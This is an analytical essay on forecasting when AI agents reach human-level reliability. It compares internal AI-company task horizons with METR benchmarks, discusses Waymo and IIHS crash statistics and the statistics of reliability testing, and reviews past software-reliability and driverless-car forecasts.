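Google has published less detail. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

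The remaining 12% is not a success rate, because a person may contribute to a change that the agent could have finished alone. Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude led, which it estimates rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading when it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI notes that the estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude. The three figures are not interchangeable, and only OpenAI's comes with task lengths.

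### Naam's 33-fold gap

In November 2026, Naam used task lengths to compare work inside OpenAI and Google with METR's chart. He took the scores of both companies' models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and converted them into the time horizons that METR's chart would imply. At 80% success, the implied horizon was 33 times longer than the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

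Naam also compared the internal figures with the best models available on September 1, whose implied 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. These larger ratios are less informative because they compare one company's daily work with what may be another company's model.

The success rates that The Rundown AI quotes allow a rough check of Naam's 12 minutes. If we place the two groups of tasks at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's log-logistic curve through those points gives OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Naam's figure is therefore plausible. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a work week in METR's latest tests.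 Forty hours is about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours, so the gap also exists at 50% success, but it is smaller.

It is harder to tell whether the two sets of horizons measure the same thing. Naam's list of critiques includes the choice of index, the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies, and impossible tasks. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate would fail whoever attempted them, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea doesn't work. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the feasible ones. On a log-logistic curve with β = 1, the impossible tasks would cut the agent's 80% horizon by 75%, but its 50% horizon by only 30%. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon.

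Human time also means different things in the two settings. METR times people who are new to a task, like a freelancer or a new hire, and thinks its estimates are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project. OpenAI's researchers know their projects, so if a newcomer needs three hours for what one of them does in one, METR's horizons are three times too long to compare with their work.

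Scoring also differs. Software can check the results of METR's tasks, and METR (2025) warned that such scoring may overestimate how well agents do in practice. METR considers its measurements unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, including the 26.7-hour horizon.

If impossible tasks and unfamiliar tasks have effects as large as assumed here, together they would account for a factor of 12 and reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. Nobody has measured either effect. But a threefold gap would be consistent with Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), which estimated in the spring that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

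These objections hardly matter to a manager who wants to know how much delegated work will get finished. That work includes the impossible tasks, so the internal figure is the right one to use. The objections do matter when comparing agents with people, who would also fail the impossible tasks.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would affect a forecast more than the gap's current size. A constant 33-fold gap delays the forecast by only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. If internal horizons grow more slowly than METR's, the delay gets longer every year.

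OpenAI's two groups of tasks can't show which is happening. The next table shows two fits to the March and October figures, one with a separate slope for each month and one with a shared slope.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% horizon, same slope | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 4.1 times |
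| 80% horizon, same slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 4.1 times |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double, and Naam is right that it is falling far behind. With the same slope, both horizons double every 3.5 months, just as METR's do. The 80% horizons in the table are extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more, so success rates on tasks of 10 to 60 minutes would help decide between the two fits. Naam's comparison covers only June to October, a short period for judging a trend.

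### Work that is easy or hard to check

METR's November update added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Reinforcement learning, which drove the gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

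A score of zero useful evaluations shows that the models fall below the standard, but not how far below or how fast they are approaching it. A forecaster therefore can't fit a trend to it, and has no good reason to use the trend from coding instead. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

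For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, and possibly more than 100 times longer. As of March 1, that meant between a month and several years of human work. The estimated horizon for random internal tasks was two to three times shorter than METR's. Using the 20-fold estimate, the same models' horizons therefore differed by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the type of task.

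Redwood Research's explanation is that on these tasks an agent can write its own tests and revise its work until they pass. A bad decision then slows the work but doesn't ruin the result. In hazard-rate terms, most mistakes are no longer fatal. The largest difference was between tasks that an agent can check itself and tasks that only its developers can check. Results on tasks that nobody can easily check were not much worse than on tasks that only developers can check.

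The evidence is less systematic than METR's. It comes from demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, and from the author's own trials. In two of the trials, agents worked on software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. They produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, but the code quality was low. On a research task that needed good ideas, the same setup made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. People tend to demonstrate things that work, so the 20-fold figure could be too high.

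A long 50% horizon also doesn't make these agents reliable. Redwood Research expected that at the end of 2026, agents would have 50% horizons of years to decades on easily checked software tasks, but 90% horizons of only hours or days. If that forecast was right, an agent could often complete a year-long project and still not be reliable enough to do a week's work unchecked.

### Reweighting and its limits

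If the log records the condition along with each failure, a forecaster can correct for a change in the mix. Applying the refund agent's second-season failure rates to the first season's mix gives 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%, half of the original 1.9%, so repairs halved the failure rate for that mix. To forecast the third season, the company would extend the failure-rate trend for each kind of request separately, predict the new mix, and combine them with the same formula.

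Reweighting is only as precise as the data for the condition that is about to become common. After the first season, the company had seen 10 failures in 100 disputes, so the true rate could have been from about 5% to 18%. If disputes made up 40% of requests, that uncertainty alone would mean an overall failure rate between 2.6% and 7.6%. Testing 500 disputes and 500 routine requests, instead of following the current mix, would have halved the standard error of the forecast from 1.2 percentage points to 0.6 with the same number of tests.

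The categories also have to be narrow enough. If next season's disputes involve foreign currencies and this season's did not, "disputed" is too broad a category, and the reweighted forecast will be too optimistic.

Because of these requirements, nobody can yet reweight METR's results to predict how agents would perform on work inside a company. OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. An analyst could sort METR's tasks the same way and weight them to match OpenAI's mix of work. But METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and few resemble deciding what to work on. OpenAI's logs wouldn't supply the missing data, because high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents produce.

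If a condition never appears in the record, there is no observed failure rate to reweight. It could add anything from zero to its full share of use to the overall failure rate. If 2% of next season's refunds are of an entirely new kind, they will add between 0 and 2 percentage points, which could almost double this agent's failure rate.

Statisticians can at least estimate how often new kinds of case will turn up. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of cases. If 12 kinds of refund request appeared exactly once among 1,000 requests, the chance that the next request is of a kind the agent hasn't seen is about 1.2%. This works only while requests keep coming from the same source, so a count of unusual events on city streets can't be used to estimate how many a car will meet on a freeway.

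Pan and colleagues propose that evidence gathered inside the operating envelope shouldn't count outside it. Under this rule, a company entering a new condition starts again with zero exposure and under human supervision. It also needs a separate forecast for that condition. It can use the rate of improvement from the old condition as a first guess, but it has to wait for real failures in the new one to estimate the failure rate itself.

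## What human-level reliability means and how much evidence shows it

The refund company took its target of one failure in 2,000 hours from its clerks' record. For a real system, someone has to measure the human baseline, which is the failure rate of people doing the same work under the same conditions. The measured rate depends on which failures they count and which people and conditions they choose. The company then needs evidence that its system has reached the target, and a stricter target takes more evidence.

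### Which failures and which drivers

Driving is the easiest case, because US agencies have counted crashes and miles for decades. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, uses 2013 figures of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. A self-driving car could do better than human drivers on one of these measures but not on another, for instance if it braked so hard for pedestrians that other cars often hit it from behind.

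All three figures are estimates. People don't report every injury or crash, and including estimates of the unreported ones raises the rates to 103 injuries and 382 crashes. The death rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, about 2.4% a year, largely because vehicles became safer. A forecaster can almost ignore this decline if the system's failure rate halves every few months. But if the failure rate falls by only 5% a year, the decline in the human rate nearly doubles the time the system takes to reach human level.

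The average also includes drunk drivers, whom few people would choose as a standard. Alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers account for 1% of miles, the death rate for everyone else is about 0.65 per 100 million miles, 40% below the average. The 1% is a guess, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

The choice of standard can also affect how fast driverless cars improve. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that a looser standard might help cars match the average driver sooner and save more lives overall, but that public anger over a crash could stop the industry.

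### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same places. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
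| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's counts come from crash reports it must file with the federal road safety agency and include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human counts come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

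The matching makes a large difference. The human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. The national figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles counts injured people instead of crashed vehicles, leaves out unreported injuries, and includes freeways and quiet rural roads. Comparing Waymo's 67 injury crashes with that figure would make Waymo look only 13% better than people.

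Comparisons with human drivers can also go wrong by mixing units. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A fleet that drove as well as people would be in 3.3 crashes per million miles, and would look 74% worse than people if an analyst compared that rate with the 1.9. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers.

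Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison isn't corrected for underreporting and still shows an 82% reduction, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on this correction.

The result for serious crashes is less precise because there were so few. The published percentages imply that Waymo had 3, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

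Waymo's comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, includes no city with much snow, and pools every software version the company has used without a driver. Its human baseline is the average driver. Waymo compares its cars with an unimpaired, attentive driver only in studies of how each would avoid a collision, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Insurance claims offer a partial substitute. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Drivers of the newest cars are the stricter baseline, since these figures put their claims about 20% below those of drivers overall.

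Waymo's safety record is much better than the average driver's, but it shows no trend that a forecaster could extend. The cumulative reduction in injury crashes was 82% after about 170 million miles and still 82% after 220 million, according to a June blog post by Waymo (2026). If the crash rate had halved over the most recent 100 million miles, the cumulative reduction would have risen to about 85%. A change in the mix of cities over that period could have hidden a smaller improvement.

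Waymo may also have less left to fix than its crash count suggests. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Its reduction for these was only 48%, compared with 96% at intersections. Even a car that never made a mistake would sometimes get hit, so this measure cannot follow a growth curve that falls to zero.

### The insurers' comparison

In a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US auto insurers fund, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than people over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

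The 68% reduction covers crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police, and the researchers had to judge which ones those were. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but usually not one in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene. They judged that 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies qualified, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars. If they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 37%.

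The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Waymo itself reports a much larger reduction in San Francisco, 90% for injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo gives busy districts extra weight, which raises its human baseline.

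Waymo is the only company whose crash rate can be calculated, because federal rules require self-driving car companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### Why agents rarely have a human baseline

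Most work agents do has no equivalent of police reports and mileage statistics. An office knows how many refunds its clerks issue, but it learns of a mistake only if a customer complains or a supervisor checks. METR's human testers were working on unfamiliar tasks and often failed for unrelated reasons, so their success rates don't show how often people fail at their own jobs. A comparison between people and agents also has to use tasks of the same length, because people's success rates fall less steeply than agents' as tasks get longer.

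Measuring the baseline properly takes a lot of checking. Kalra and Paddock give a formula for how many failures an analyst must see to estimate a rate to within a fraction δ, with 95% confidence:

x = (1.96/δ)².

Estimating a failure rate to within 20% requires observing 96 failures. If clerks get one refund in 1,000 wrong, someone would have to recheck about 96,000 refunds to find that many errors, and check them more accurately than the clerks processed them.

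The company also has to decide whether the agent will replace only the clerks or their supervisor as well. Suppose the supervisor catches 80% of the clerks' mistakes before the money goes out. The office as a whole then fails a fifth as often as a clerk working alone. An agent that works under the same supervisor should match the clerk's failure rate, but one that replaces both should match the office's.

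In some jobs, people fail often enough that human-level reliability is an easy target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

### The case for 99.9% or more

Without a baseline, some researchers set an absolute target. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about their reliability study, argue that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. Above that level, they think, failures would be so rare that their unpredictability would no longer matter. They don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

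For a company that issues 10,000 refunds a month, 99% success means 100 wrong refunds a month, 99.9% means 10, and 99.999% means one every ten months. The proposed range, 99.9% to 99.999%, covers a hundredfold difference in failures, and the post doesn't derive either end from what failures cost or how often people fail.

A company can work out its own threshold. If checking a refund costs $1 and catches every mistake, and the average mistake costs $200, checking saves money only when the agent fails more than 0.5% of the time, so the company could stop checking at 99.5% success. If the average mistake cost $100,000, the threshold would be 99.999%.

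It also seems odd to require 99.9% reliability from an agent when the people doing the job manage only 99%. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time would halve the failures. The best argument for a stricter standard is that copies of one agent, like Waymo's cars, can all make the same mistake at once. An agent could therefore match the human average and still cause many more failures on its worst days than human workers do on theirs.

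The forecast also depends on how long each extra nine of reliability takes. Rabanser and colleagues expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Progress could still be fast if each of these steps is quick. Going from 90% to 99.999% takes four steps, which would take four years at one year per step or twenty years at five. They acknowledge that reliability could improve quickly in absolute terms even if it lags behind accuracy.

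### How many successes in a row

The most direct way to show that a system meets its target is to run it and count failures. If an agent fails each task independently with probability f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of f or higher with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tasks to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f.

After n successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing 99.9% success at this confidence level takes 2,995 successes in a row. If the agent fails once, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the test grows to about 4,700 tasks. With two failures, it grows to about 6,300.

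Good agents often fail such a test. An agent that fails one task in 2,000 has half the failure rate that a 99.9% target allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. An agent that fails one in 10,000 has a 74% chance. The test also needs 3,000 different tasks, not 300 tasks run ten times each, and their mix has to match what the agent will meet in use.

Kalra and Paddock apply this formula to cars. They also calculate how many miles of driving would give an 80% chance of showing that a car is better than human drivers, if its true failure rate is 20% lower than theirs.

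| Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show the car is no worse | Miles to show it is 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

If a car's death rate is only 5% lower than that of human drivers, the test distance needed rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. The closer a system is to human performance, the more testing it takes to tell whether it is better or worse.

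Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive enough miles to show that their cars were safe before releasing them. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo covered about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 11 billion would take 55 years. But Waymo gets those miles by carrying passengers, so the evidence comes after the decision to deploy.

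Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is almost exactly the 275 million in the table, but it doesn't settle whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The table's figure applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been in only one fatal crash with one death, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have one death or none about 20% of the time.

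### Where testing runs out

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test for that standard. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the mean time to failure is 10 billion hours. One failure would take an average of over a million years to appear with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

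They then ask whether a reliability growth model could shorten the test by predicting the result of repairs. In one example, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. They extend the trend and estimate that the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes. The model can estimate how many fixes remain, but it can't shorten the test, because programmers can't fix a bug until it causes a failure, and at ten inputs per second the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

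Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem starting at much lower reliability. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the total test time rose almost twelvefold. By then, most of the remaining faults were rare. They stress that this limit comes from the shortage of failures, so a better model can't remove it. They consider growth models suitable only for relatively modest reliability goals.

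Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. Human driving is close to that level, with one death in about 3.7 million hours at 25 miles per hour. Most agents have lower reliability targets. An agent that fails one in 1,000 hour-long tasks is far from ultrareliable, so these arguments don't prevent a company from showing that its agent is as reliable as a clerk.

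Butler and Finelli also make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. Many agents qualify, since a company can run thousands of copies at once. But they point out that someone must also check whether each answer is right. If that takes ten minutes per refund, checking 3,000 refunds takes 500 hours. The 300,000 needed to show 99.999% success would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's work. Ashmore (2014) similarly concludes in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all of them.

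### Adding evidence from before the test

These calculations treat the test as the only evidence. Strigini defends the RAND result on that assumption in a 2025 mailing-list exchange, preserved by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A company with other evidence, such as a mathematical check of the car's emergency braking software, may need fewer miles.

Zhao, Strigini and colleagues developed a way to count that evidence without exaggerating it. A full Bayesian prior gives a probability for every possible failure rate before the test, and few engineers can honestly state one. An engineer might be 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, but unable to say how the other 10% is divided among higher failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior that fits this partial statement and uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence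 in the claim.

For a test without deaths, the calculation is short. Let p be the human death rate, ε the much lower rate that the engineers aimed for, and θ their confidence before the test that they achieved it. The least favorable prior puts probability θ on a car with a death rate of exactly ε, and the rest on a car just worse than p. A much worse car would probably reveal itself in the test, so one that barely misses the target is the hardest to rule out. To claim with confidence c that the car is at least as safe as people, the company needs

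n = ln[(c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (p − ε)

miles without a death. With p = 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε a hundredth of that, and c = 95%, the results are:

| Confidence before the test | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90% as examples of weak and strong prior evidence. At 50%, the answer is almost the same as the standard 275 million. At 95%, the company needs no test, because it already believes the car is far safer than it has to show.

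That last row shows how much the prior matters. To drive 206 million fewer miles, the company has to justify 90% confidence in a much stronger claim than the one it is testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning and can be verified by conventional engineering methods. They say that how to get strong enough evidence for cars is an unsolved problem.

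The same formula works for less demanding systems. If a company is 90% confident that its agent fails at most one task in 10,000, it needs about 830 straight successes to claim a 99.9% success rate, instead of about 3,000. Zhao and colleagues think growth models could help supply this prior. A forecast based on the failure trend would then reduce testing without replacing it, provided the latest update hadn't broken the trend.

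### What one death does to the claim

A single death increases the distance needed much more in the conservative calculation than in the standard one. The standard requirement rises from 275 million to 435 million miles, while the conservative one, with 90% prior confidence, rises from 69 million to about 1.56 billion.

The increase is so large because a death changes the least favorable prior, which then puts its 90% on a car with the lowest death rate allowed. Zhao and colleagues set that limit at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since even a car with perfect software could lose a tire on the highway. A death in such a car would be almost impossible, so the one that happened is strong evidence that the car is the bad kind. If the company could show that its good car has a rate of exactly ε, about one death in 9 billion miles, it would need only about 500 million miles. Most of the added distance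 therefore comes from not knowing the good car's death rate.

The 1.56 billion figure also assumes that the death was bad luck and that the company does not change the car. If engineers find a cause and change the design, the old miles were driven by a different car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the longer 2020 version of the study, calculates how much of the old evidence carries over. In its example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence, the new version needs 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs 170 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* notes the apparent paradox that 170 million is more than the old version needed from scratch. The reason is that an 80% assurance that the new version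 is no worse is weaker than the direct evidence of safety available for the old one.

### How the target moves the date

If an agent's failure rate halves every 3.6 to 4.3 months, about as fast as METR's time horizons have recently doubled, cutting it tenfold takes 3.3 halvings, or 12 to 14 months. The next table starts from an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks. The last column assumes that the refund company handles 10,000 requests a month, checks every one, and sees no failures.

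| Target | Time for the trend to reach it | Straight successes needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12–14 months | 300 | 1 day |
| 99.9% | 24–29 months | 3,000 | 9 days |
| 99.99% | 36–43 months | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 99.999% | 48–57 months | 300,000 | 30 months |

Choosing one end of Rabanser and colleagues' range over the other therefore moves the forecast by about two years or more, before any testing. On the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate would take longer, at 20 to 24 months.

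Small disagreements about the human baseline matter much less when a system improves this quickly. If the clerks fail half as often as the company thought, its agent matches them about four months later. Waymo's disengagement rate fell much more slowly, by 43% in seven years, which is a halving every 8.6 years. If a car's death rate fell at that pace, changing the target from the average driver to the sober driver in the earlier example would delay the date the car reaches it by more than six years.

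At the strictest targets, the test also takes longer than the life of the version under test. Showing 99.999% success would take 30 months, and if the trend held, the failure rate would fall by a factor of more than 100 in that time. The company would probably have replaced the tested version several times by then. To apply the evidence to the current version, it would have to show that none of the replacements had made the agent worse.

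## How past forecasts turned out

The dates in the last table assume that a trend continues for between one and almost five years. Past forecasts give some idea of how often trends last that long. Some were based on fitted curves, some came from companies that sell cars, and some were the judgments of AI researchers.

### Growth models in ordinary software

Researchers test a growth model by fitting it to the early part of a finished failure record and predicting the rest. Different models can give very different answers about the same software, so Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, offered ways to choose a model for each application instead of naming one as best overall. According to Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models using defects data*, the 1986 study compared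 ten models by five methods, and the best predictor depended on the method.

*Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) includes a larger test that Miller ran with Peter Keiller on the failure records of 20 programs. They divided each program's running time into tenths, fitted six curves after every tenth, and predicted how many failures were still to come. They also tried eight automatic rules for choosing among the six curves, based on how well each curve fitted the data or had predicted so far. They could not strongly recommend any of the 14 methods. Many gave useful predictions for programs that needed only moderate reliability, but Keiller and Miller noted that nobody had shown the statistical fits to be better than a curve drawn by eye.

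Two of their records, both from Musa's collection, show how much the result depends on the program. The forecasts below come from curves drawn through the failure counts at 10% and 50% of the running time.

| | System 1 | System 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the first half | 104 | 79 |
| Second half, Goel-Okumoto forecast | 5 | 0 |
| Second half, Musa-Okumoto forecast | 27 | 7 |
| Second half, power-law forecast | 40 | 8 |
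| Second half, recorded | 32 | 22 |

For System 1, forecasts from two of the three curves were reasonably close. System 40 failed only four times between 20% and 60% of its running time, then 22 times in the remaining 40%. None of the three curves allows the failure rate to rise again once a system has been improving. A rise that large suggests someone changed the software or the tests, though the published counts don't include the reason.

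Ullah and colleagues tested eight models on 50 records. They fitted each model to the first two-thirds of each record and counted a prediction as correct if it came within 10% of the final number of failures. The table shows the number of records on which a model both fitted well and predicted correctly.

| | System tests (22 records) | Field use (10) | Open-source software (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
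| Musa-Okumoto | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Inflection S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Musa-Okumoto was the best model for system tests and nearly the worst for open-source software, where it predicted too many failures. The inflection S-shaped curve did best overall, but it was right on only 21 of the 50 records. The open-source results are weaker evidence than they look, because the 18 records come from different versions of four projects.

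A model that closely fits past failures can still predict future ones badly. In *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022), Mičko, Chren and Rossi fitted nine curves to 88 projects, and eight of them explained more than 93% of the variation on average. They cite an earlier study in which the Weibull curve fitted best but predicted worst. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) concludes that nobody can tell in advance which model, if any, will be accurate for a given project.

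Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025) made the most recent comparison, in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*. They fitted six standard curves to the first half of each of 60 failure records and used the closest one to predict the running total through the second half. The median error was 15.5%. A neural network they trained on artificial failure records reduced this to 11.9%.

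An error of 15.5% understates how far off the forecast was, because the running total includes all the failures that had already happened. For System 1, 15.5% of the final total is 21 failures, about two-thirds of the 32 that were still to come at the halfway point.

### Tandem's four releases

Wood used the Goel-Okumoto model at Tandem to estimate how many defects would remain in the company's software when it shipped. He compared the model's predictions with the defects found in the first year of use.

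| | Predicted | Found in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Release 1 | 33 | 34 |
| Release 2 | 64 | 8 |
| Release 3 | 23 | 20 |
| Release 4 | 10 | 9 |

Three of the four forecasts were within 15%. The forecast for Release 2 was eight times too high, mainly because the conditions of use had changed. Very few customers ran that preliminary version, so most of its remaining defects had little chance to cause trouble. When Wood treated Releases 2 and 3 as one product that had gained new code partway through testing, he forecast 33 defects, and 28 were found. He writes that the differences between releases were visible during testing, but also that he looked into Release 2 because its forecast was so far off. Hindsight may account for some of the combined model's accuracy.

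The accuracy of the Release 1 forecast depended heavily on the choice of curve. At the end of testing, when Tandem had found 100 defects, the models' estimates of the total ranged from 102 to 462. The Goel-Okumoto model predicted 133, and the actual total was 134. But the same model gave by far the worst forecast for Waymo's disengagements.

Wood also found that forecasts became stable only after about 60% of the planned testing period. With 58% of the test hours completed, the Goel-Okumoto model predicted 23 more defects for Release 1, but 59 more appeared. Tandem knew roughly when testing would end, whereas nobody knows how far along AI agents are toward human-level reliability.

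### Dates for driverless cars

Car companies announced their dates to customers and investors, usually without any reliability data.

| Announcement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Google, September 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Google's project, by then called Waymo, began carrying members of the public with safety drivers in 2017 and opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 |
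| Ford, August 2016: driverless ride-hailing cars in large numbers in 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in October 2022, before opening a driverless public service |
| Tesla, October 2016: a drive from Los Angeles to New York without human input by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive by then |
| General Motors, November 2017: a large Cruise service in big cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 and lost its California permits in October 2023 |
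| Tesla, April 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020, and opened a small service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car |

By late 2026, Waymo was running driverless cars on streets in several US cities. It had also offered driverless freeway rides but paused them nationwide in November. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

Only GM based its date on anything like a trend. The company's president, Dan Ammann, told investors that the cars would be ready in 2019 if the current rate of change continued, but GM published no curve or human-level target that outsiders could check.

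Cruise's disengagement record could not have shown when its cars would match human drivers, because nobody outside the company knew what share of disengagements had prevented a crash. Its test cars averaged about 12,000 miles per disengagement in 2019, and the disengagement rate was falling by about 58% a year. American drivers have one reported crash about every 526,000 miles. If every disengagement had prevented a crash, Cruise's trend would have reached the human rate in late 2023. If one in ten had, it would have done so in early 2021, and if only one in 43 had, the cars had already reached it in 2019. Testing had also been too slow. When Ammann, by then head of Cruise, postponed the service in July 2019, he said the cars needed more of it.

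Tesla's record was enough to rule out the first date it forecast. In its 2016 filing with California, the company reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, or one every three miles. To have even a 50% chance of driving 2,800 miles across the country without a disengagement, its cars would have needed to average about 4,000 miles between them. Tesla would have had to improve 1,300-fold in 14 months, halving its disengagement rate every six weeks. Waymo took three years to improve ninefold.

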